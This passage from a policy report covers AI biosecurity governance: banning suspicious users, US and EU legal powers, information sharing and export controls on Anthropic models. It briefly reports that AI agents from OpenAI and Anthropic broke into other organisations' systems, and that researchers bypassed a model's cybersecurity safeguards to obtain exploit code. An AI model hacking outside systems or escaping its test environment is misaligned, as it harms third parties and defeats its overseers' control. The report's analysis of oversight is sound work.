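A user's circumstances can make a harmful purpose more or less likely. Anthropic treated the chikungunya proposal's link to the military institute as a reason for suspicion, and users in all five cases had got around its location rules. Yet military laboratories also study vaccines, and a scientist in a country without legal access to Claude may just want help with a grant application. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* noted that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of outright nefarious use and had banned the accounts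 as a precaution.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and gave no particular cause for concern, despite these connections.

Anthropic's caution about intent can easily get lost when others repeat the story. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, introduced all five cases as attempts at "malicious activity", but Anthropic had used that phrase for its whole report, which also covers spies and fraudsters. If Anthropic had named the scientists, readers might have concluded that it was accusing them of building weapons.

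### From an automated flag to the police

In the chikungunya case, an automated block led to a human review, an investigation of related accounts and then bans. A developer that bans suspicious users also has to decide whether to tell the authorities.

The main US law on whether a developer may report a user's messages to the government is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing the contents, but there are several exceptions. One, in section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, lets a company give communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers account records, such as a customer's name. Neither exception requires disclosure.

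Congress wrote the law for services such as email and remote data storage, and it remains unsettled how far the law covers chatbot conversations. If it applies, a credible plan to release a virus next week would easily qualify as an emergency, but a proposal for years of laboratory research probably would not.

Anthropic did not explain its legal basis for sharing the chikungunya findings. It may not have relied on the emergency exception. A company can describe in general terms how a platform works without revealing what any customer wrote. Another exception lets companies disclose information to protect their own rights or property, and it might cover an investigation of accounts that broke Anthropic's access rules.

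Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know about it. No equivalent federal duty appears to exist for a suspected biological threat, so a developer can ban a suspicious user without reporting them to anyone. Some newer AI laws require developers to report incidents involving serious failures and harms, but not every suspicious user.

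The companies' statements also let them choose whether to report a user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Google's privacy policy allows it to disclose personal information when doing so is legal and reasonably necessary to protect the public. Anthropic wrote that it would report users whose malicious purpose was obvious, but it was describing a "simple world" in which harmful and beneficial uses were easy to tell apart. None of these statements specifies how much evidence of a biological threat would lead to a report.

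OpenAI's imminence test works better for a threatened shooting than for a weapons project. Someone might work on a pathogen for months before an attack was imminent, and by then might no longer need the chatbot. With a lower threshold, OpenAI would catch more such projects early, but it would also report more innocent people to the police.

### Ten dangerous conversations in 100 million

Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 are dangerous. Its software catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That adds about 100,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flagged conversation in 10,000 is dangerous.

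If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would have little chance of finding the 10 that mattered. Reviewing the flags first would take the company more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each, or over four years for one full-time employee.

Suppose human reviewers clear 99% of the innocent conversations but also clear one dangerous conversation by mistake. Investigators then examine the remaining accounts more closely, again clearing 99% of the innocent conversations and missing another dangerous one.

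| After this step | Innocent conversations still under suspicion | Dangerous conversations still under suspicion | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Human review | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Investigation | 10 | 8 | 44% |

If the company waits until the investigation is over, it makes 18 referrals, 10 of them about innocent conversations. If it refers cases straight after human review, it makes 1,009 referrals, which catches one more dangerous conversation but adds 990 false reports. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what officials do with a report, since a discreet check of public records does much less harm than a raid on a laboratory.

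Real errors wouldn't be spread so evenly. A human reviewer may misjudge a conversation for the same reason the software did. False alarms would fall mainly on people who work with viruses and toxins, so the software might flag the same scientist repeatedly. The company also wouldn't know how many dangerous conversations it had missed, because nobody would have examined them.

It makes sense for a developer to require more evidence before taking actions that do more damage and are harder to undo. A blocked answer may delay a scientist by a few minutes, while a ban may interrupt weeks of work. A police referral could lead to questioning or visa trouble, and although the developer can restore an account, it can't take back a report to the police.

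### What a wrongly banned scientist can do

Anthropic and OpenAI let banned users appeal, but each company decides appeals against its own bans. A scientist who appeals can explain the research and provide evidence, such as a letter from an employer or a safety committee's approval. Someone whose work regularly triggers the filters may do better to apply for trusted access, if the developer offers it for that kind of research.

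A banned scientist will find it difficult to appeal without knowing what caused the ban. The developer may not want to identify the message that led to it, since doing so could help an attacker avoid detection. Suing is unlikely to be a quick solution in the United States, where companies' terms usually give them wide freedom to close accounts.

A scientist banned by mistake could use another company's chatbot, but might lose saved conversations and any software built around the old one. If developers share lists of suspicious users, other companies could turn the scientist away too, so any shared list would need a way to correct errors.

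Bans can be hardest on people who follow the rules. The operator in the chikungunya case returned within days, while a scientist who uses a real name and a university's payment card may stay locked out until an appeal succeeds. If a developer mistakenly reports a scientist to the police, the scientist may never find out and so can't correct the mistake.

### Why one company sees only part of the picture

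Someone working on a biological weapon might use several chatbots, order DNA from more than one supplier and buy equipment elsewhere. Each company would see only a small part of the project, which could look like ordinary research. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints the main points of an August 2026 RAND report, says the signals from each company may form a recognisable pattern only when someone combines them.

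Once the chikungunya platform began sending biology requests to other companies' models, Anthropic could no longer see every request. The other companies might receive one without knowing about Anthropic's investigation. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies, giving them information they couldn't have obtained from their own records.

The Frontier Model Forum runs the main formal arrangement for sharing information between developers. All its member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. In testimony to Congress, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not among them, so a user who switches from Claude to one of their models has moved to a company the agreement doesn't cover.

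Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about the people who may be responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

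The definition of a threat seems to cover an intermediary that gets around a developer's access rules. It less clearly covers someone who uses an ordinary account to ask worrying questions about a virus. The list deals with biological weapons mainly as something a model might be able to help with, rather than something a particular customer might be planning.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the arrangement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum's legal and technical systems protect trade secrets and help members comply with antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors.

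The update didn't give the number of exchanges or describe a case in which sharing had stopped a dangerous user. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already found that details of how the agreement was used were unclear, and the update only partly answers that criticism. The Forum plans a trial with non-member developers and, where needed, more channels to governments.

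The Forum also distinguishes this continuing exchange from a formal incident report. Its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a way for companies, researchers and governments to learn from one another and prevent harm. An incident report instead goes to a designated government body after a qualifying event. A pattern of odd biology questions may be useful to another developer long before it qualifies as an incident.

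If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it also limits what developers can tell one another. A company could generally give a competitor account records but not the contents of conversations, unless an exception applies. Other privacy laws and the company's own promises may restrict sharing further. The competitor might therefore receive an account name without the evidence needed to judge whether the suspicion was justified.

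### RAND's nine-part strategy

The RAND report proposes a much broader system than the Forum's. It covers attacks at least 10 times the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic and examines the steps an attacker would have to complete beforehand. Steph Guerra, the lead author, explained in a RAND podcast (2026) that the report recommends nine measures because an attacker might get around any one of them.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes four broad aims for the nine measures: to control access to dangerous information, make materials harder to obtain, detect misuse and deter attacks. RAND expects the first two to work best against individuals with few resources. A government or another well-funded group might get around those controls, so RAND also wants to convince such groups that an attack would harm their own interests and be unlikely to succeed. Public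 health preparations can help, because a country that can contain an outbreak quickly is a less attractive target.

RAND wants a central system for detecting misuse that combines data from AI companies, DNA suppliers and other businesses, because no single organisation has enough information on its own. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) more specifically recommends screening metadata and audit logs before anyone makes the DNA. These records could give a supplier some of the history behind an order as well as the sequence.

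Combining information from different companies could help with a case like the chikungunya platform, but it could also produce new false alarms. Many legitimate virologists use several AI models and order DNA from different suppliers, so a system that treated this combination as suspicious would flag a lot of them. The system would also need to recognise the same person in different companies' records, which is hardest when that person is hiding their identity.

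RAND acknowledges that its strategy needs clearer laws, new research and international cooperation. Restricting biological data could also slow medical progress. Guerra's answer is to keep funding large biological datasets but reserve the riskiest for legitimate scientists, she told Axios. This would help protect open research, although scientists without a well-known employer could again struggle to prove that they qualify.

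### Privacy and surveillance

In the hypothetical example, software has to screen 100 million conversations to find 10 dangerous ones. The others may include medical worries, unpublished ideas and questions that people wouldn't ask a colleague. Users who know that a stranger or the police might read their words may avoid legitimate subjects.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that software does the first check and people see only a small fraction of what users write. In the example, reviewers read about one conversation in 1,000, which is far less intrusive than reading everything but still exposes about 100,000 innocent conversations. An investigation can also affect bystanders. In the orthopoxvirus case, banning the reseller's account affected all its customers, not only the one who wanted the grant application.

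Anthropic argues that developers can see threats that governments can't. Its example is the toxin researcher's progress reports, which accidentally revealed information that could help with defence. Early warning could give governments time to respond through policy or, in extreme cases, the police. Critics might worry that a company learned about a foreign government's research programme by reading what a scientist had typed into a writing assistant.

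In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but generally not searches that a company conducts on its own initiative. The police may therefore receive information from a developer that they would have needed a warrant to collect themselves. If officials direct the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, so a law requiring developers to search for biological threats could face constitutional objections that voluntary monitoring avoids.

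Developers may also treat some scientists as suspects because of where they work, as Anthropic did in its 30-day search. Anthropic has some justification, since a state programme is more likely than a lone novice to have the laboratory and staff to act on a model's advice. But a scientist's nationality or employer is weak evidence about a particular project, and a company that relied on it too heavily would mostly investigate innocent people.

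Anthropic concluded from the five cases that developers can safely offer their strongest biological capabilities only if they verify users and their institutions and keep some data for investigations. The company already sells access on similar terms, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The toxin cases do support the conclusion, because no filter could have determined the researchers' intentions from their questions alone. But keeping more data gives hackers more to steal and governments more to demand.

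Developers could reduce the intrusion by sharing only account identifiers at first, deleting records of unconfirmed suspicions after a fixed period and recording every disclosure. They could also publish each year how many users they banned for suspected biological misuse, how many they referred to the authorities and how many bans they reversed on appeal. These figures wouldn't identify anyone, and a high rate of successful appeals would suggest that a company was banning people too readily.

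## What can the European Union compel?

Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the European Commission can legally require a developer to hand over documents, open a model to testing and strengthen its safeguards. It can also keep a model off the European market and fine the developer. These powers come from the EU AI Act and apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission uses them through its AI Office.

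### Which models the strictest rules cover

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the market, called its provider, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most providers must also keep technical documentation. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have duties that concern biological weapons. The Act uses this term for risks that arise from the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health or security on a large scale.

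Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. Training computation is a crude guide to biological danger, but officials can use it before anyone has tested the model. A specialised tool such as the DNA model Evo 2 would probably fall outside these rules because it isn't a general-purpose model.

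Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware from attack. The Commission expects providers to address chemical and biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

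The article doesn't mention classifiers or account monitoring, and it sets no maximum failure rate for a filter. The Commission and a provider could therefore agree on a test result and still disagree about whether the provider had broken the law.

Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explained. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

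### What the Code of Practice adds

Much of the missing detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk, names four risks that signatories must always assess. One is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A model could do this by making an attack possible for more people or by making it more destructive.

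Companies still set their own limits on acceptable risk, but they must define those limits in measurable terms and send the AI Office a report on each model. At least for officials, this should ease thezvi's objection that Anthropic hadn't said what score would trigger CB-2.

Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the named risks, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable comparison model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

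Both exceptions could come up often in biology. Developers release new versions every few weeks, and a company could decide that each one was no riskier than the last, as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5. Few biologists also understand AI safeguards. The AI Office can question a company's use of either exception, but the model may already be on sale by then.

The Code asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators for good-faith testing. This resembles the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, although the company still selects the evaluators.

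The Code also covers responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that providers have to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. One manager might be responsible for keeping a biology classifier running, while someone else checks that it is on. Such a check might have caught the 11-month gap in Anthropic's screening of contractors much sooner.

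### When a company has to report an incident

The Code sets deadlines for a provider's first report to the AI Office, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
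| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Apart from the theft of weights, these categories mostly cover harm that has already happened. If a chatbot helped someone grow a dangerous virus, the company might not have to file an incident report until somebody fell ill. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to file one for its gap either, because no known harm followed. A company that discovers such a gap may have to update its report on the model, but that would alert officials more slowly.

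### Who has signed, and why it matters

Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show this another way. A company that breaks a commitment in the Code doesn't automatically breach the Act, but it loses its simplest evidence of compliance. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

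### From a request for documents to a fine

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires, plus any other information it needs to judge whether a provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In a case about biological misuse, the AI Office could ask for red-teaming reports and a list of every service the provider's classifier screens.

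If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, without first showing that the documents weren't enough.

Evaluators can get the same depth of access as an employee. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lists the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. Under Article 92 the Commission sets the terms of access, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have negotiated the terms of their embedded assessments. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a company could object that testing a filter doesn't require its weights.

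Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Worrying documents alone are not enough. The article also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

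Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models, ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out an Article 93 measure. It has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

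Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop offering a model could cost more than a fine. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

### How the scientific panel can start a case

The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. That would be 31 people on a full panel. The Commission can then choose whether to use its powers.

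People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, can also use an anonymous whistleblower tool, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about that model's provider. The general complaints tool excludes these duties, so a biologist who found a flaw in a chatbot's filter but had no professional connection to its provider would do better to approach a member of the panel.

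### A hypothetical case

Suppose a chatbot sold across the EU has a biology classifier that works well in English but often misses dangerous requests in Polish and Greek. A member of the scientific panel discovers this, and 31 members vote for an alert. The AI Office can still decide that the evidence is too weak and do nothing, which would end the matter unless the panel found another way to pursue it.

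If the Office acts, it can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, an optional discussion of the problem and possible remedies. It then asks for the company's test results in every EU language. The company can request more time, and the Commission decides whether to grant it.

The results cover only English, so the Office orders an evaluation and appoints two outside biologists. The company objects that one of them recently worked for a competitor. The Commission can consider the objection and still keep the biologist, since the company would need to prove the lack of independence "manifestly and unequivocally" to call the appointment into question. The company could also challenge the access order in the EU's courts, but would normally have to comply during the case.

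The biologists confirm the weakness, and the company offers to extend the filter to all EU languages within six weeks. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action. This seems the most likely outcome when a company can fix the fault. Or the Commission can reject the offer and order stronger measures, after giving the company a chance to respond.

If the company refuses to repair the filter, the European Commission can restrict the model until it does. The Commission can also start proceedings for a fine. Its procedural regulation then gives the company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the evidence, under strict confidentiality. The EU's courts can cancel the restriction, and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

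The Commission could move faster in an emergency. The regulation lets it temporarily keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health and the provider appears to have broken the Act. The company might argue that the Commission had exceeded its authority, because this power appears in a procedural regulation rather than in Article 93. It could also dispute whether a weak filter in two languages posed an urgent risk.

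The regulation sets deadlines for the company but none for finishing an evaluation. Since filters can change within weeks, the biologists might still be testing one that the company has already replaced.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but 24 August fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported the requests by 26 August.

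The safety requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models in use. The last two are directly relevant to biological safeguards. Mondaq describes a second set of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found that the requests were worded as if companies had already prepared their documents and had either signed the Code or met its requirements another way. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

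The Commission's best-known inquiry concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before going public. Both later supplied documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

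Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The dispute matters less for biological safeguards on a chatbot already on sale, but it could matter a great deal if the weakness were in an unreleased model used only by staff and contractors.

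By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that it asked about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. The newsletter also summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to develop its own ability to check companies' claims.

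### The negotiations over Mythos 5

The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos 5 shows how hard it can be to obtain access to a model by negotiation. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and in late May proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. The two sides then spent months discussing the terms. The US government had at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, and the White House later restricted foreign access.

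On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

ENISA wanted the model because of its hacking abilities, and ENISA's access doesn't allow the AI Office to check Anthropic's biological safeguards. The reports describe an agreement rather than an order under Article 92, so the episode didn't test the Commission's new powers.

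An order from the Commission might not have been much quicker. If the US forbade an export, Anthropic could comply with the order only by breaking American law. For a biological evaluation, the company might have to wait for an export licence. The Commission could fine it for missing the deadline, but it would still need the licence. Anthropic might also argue that the Act didn't cover a model it had not offered in the EU.

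### Does the AI Office have the people?

The EU has added 38 staff to the AI Office to enforce the Act, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They must cover every general-purpose model and every kind of risk, including copyright, manipulation and weapons, so only a few can be working on biology. UK AISI's biological tests at OpenAI alone took months.

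The scientific panel only partly fills the gap. *Article 68* requires the panel's members to have expertise in AI but doesn't mention biology, which evaluators must understand to judge a model's answers.

The Commission can bring in outside biologists, either by keeping a standing list of independent experts or by hiring them through ordinary procurement. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help with AI safety, and one part of the contract covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

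The independence rules in the European Commission's regulation make recruitment harder. When the Commission chooses an expert, it has to consider any contracts that person has had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know these safeguards best have worked with the companies that built them. Such contracts don't automatically exclude anyone, so the Commission has some room to appoint an experienced tester whose connection is minor.

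With this staff and outside help, the AI Office can probably question several companies at once about their biological safeguards and evaluate one model thoroughly. It would struggle to retest every leading developer's filters every time they change, so it would have to rely on the companies' own reports or on regular outside testing such as SecureBio's, and have its own biologists check any results that looked wrong.

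## What can US federal and state authorities compel?

Most leading AI developers are American, but the United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act. No federal agency can demand to test a model's biological safeguards, or fine a company just because its classifier is too weak. Federal officials rely on voluntary agreements and older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export control and consumer protection. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that cover biological weapons, although only California's was in force in early December 2026.

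### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. The order instructs federal agencies but creates no duties for companies. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* pointed out that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

The administration had considered a stricter approach. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described reports from May of a plan to require government clearance before some models could be released. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. The White House then called off a signing planned for 21 May over fears that the order would slow American companies. The May draft gave the government up to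 90 days with a model, and the signed order cut this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together, so officials might see a model well before the public does. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists the protections that companies get in return, including confidentiality and intellectual property safeguards.

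The order does little for biology because it covers models based on their hacking ability. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model that could guide a novice through making a virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be covered. The most advanced models tend to be good at both, so officials may receive many of the biologically dangerous ones anyway. But they would receive them as potential hacking tools, and the order doesn't provide for testing their biology filters. CAISI's separate agreements with developers, which are also voluntary, do cover biology.

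According to Mondaq, the order also states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore couldn't use the order to make a developer wait for approval, even if the early tests went badly.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

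Unlike the June order, the Accord mentions biosecurity. Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity during training and after release. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

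The external auditor's job is to assess whether the controls and monitoring "are operating as intended", in the words quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a useful check on a biology classifier, but the company decides what the classifier is intended to do. If the company had chosen to screen customers but not contractors, an auditor could still find that the classifier was operating as intended.

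The Accord also leaves most of the terms of the audit open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and doesn't specify a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. A brief review that accepted most of the company's claims without checking them could satisfy the Accord as easily as the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

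On 4 October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### How export controls took Fable 5 offline

In the strongest federal action so far against a particular model, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. He sent the company a letter imposing the requirement on 12 June 2026, three days after it released the models. The action was unrelated to the June order or biology. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It could not reliably check users' nationality in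 real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, getting the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the finding was minor because every other model it tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

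Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. Fable 5 returned the next day.

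No federal agency can order a developer to improve a classifier, but the threat of a longer shutdown led one developer to do so in under three weeks. The case was the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Lutnick's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to almost all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone chat with a model exports anything. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The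 department might respond that a foreign company could copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but since the department has lifted the controls, a court may never settle the question.

The department would have a better argument if the problem were biological. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained that the department can privately tell a company it needs a licence for any activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, treats a model's individual answers as the controlled technology. That description fits an answer explaining how to produce a controlled pathogen much better than it fits a chatbot as a whole.

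Export controls would still be a crude way to protect the public from biological misuse. They target foreigners, so a company that could verify nationality might comply by cutting off every foreign scientist while an American attacker kept using the model. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which would probably include an open-weight model after publication. And because the department can act by confidential letter, other developers may not learn what failing prompted the action or how to avoid the same treatment.

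After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. These promises aren't limited to hacking, so they should cover biology. The company faces no penalty for breaking them, but it knows the government could send another letter. Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that this risk could also complicate Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

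### False claims about safeguards

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and Congress did not limit it to any industry. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

If a developer advertised that its biology filters check every conversation but ran one of its services without them, the FTC could demand internal documents, bring a case and seek an order barring the false claim. The agency's privacy and data security settlements have often required outside assessments for up to 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could give outsiders long-term access to its safeguards. The developer would usually pay no civil penalty for a first deceptive claim, but it could face large penalties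 for violating the resulting order.

This power's main weakness is that it depends on what the company has claimed. A developer with poor filters that makes no promises about them hasn't deceived anyone, and a company caught exaggerating can correct its advertisement without improving its filters. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework may not care whether it would refuse to help a stranger make a virus, although a hospital or university might.

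The FTC could use the ban on unfair practices against a developer with a weak filter, even if the developer had made no false claims. The agency would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. It has brought such cases over careless data security, where thieves had often already stolen customers' information. With a biology filter, it would be trying to prove that an attack was likely when none had happened, using evidence about uplift that scientists still dispute.

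On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation lets the FTC obtain documents that the companies don't publish, but it doesn't mean that anyone has broken the law.

### Emergency powers and government contracts

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. The government can require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers and to provide information about what they make.

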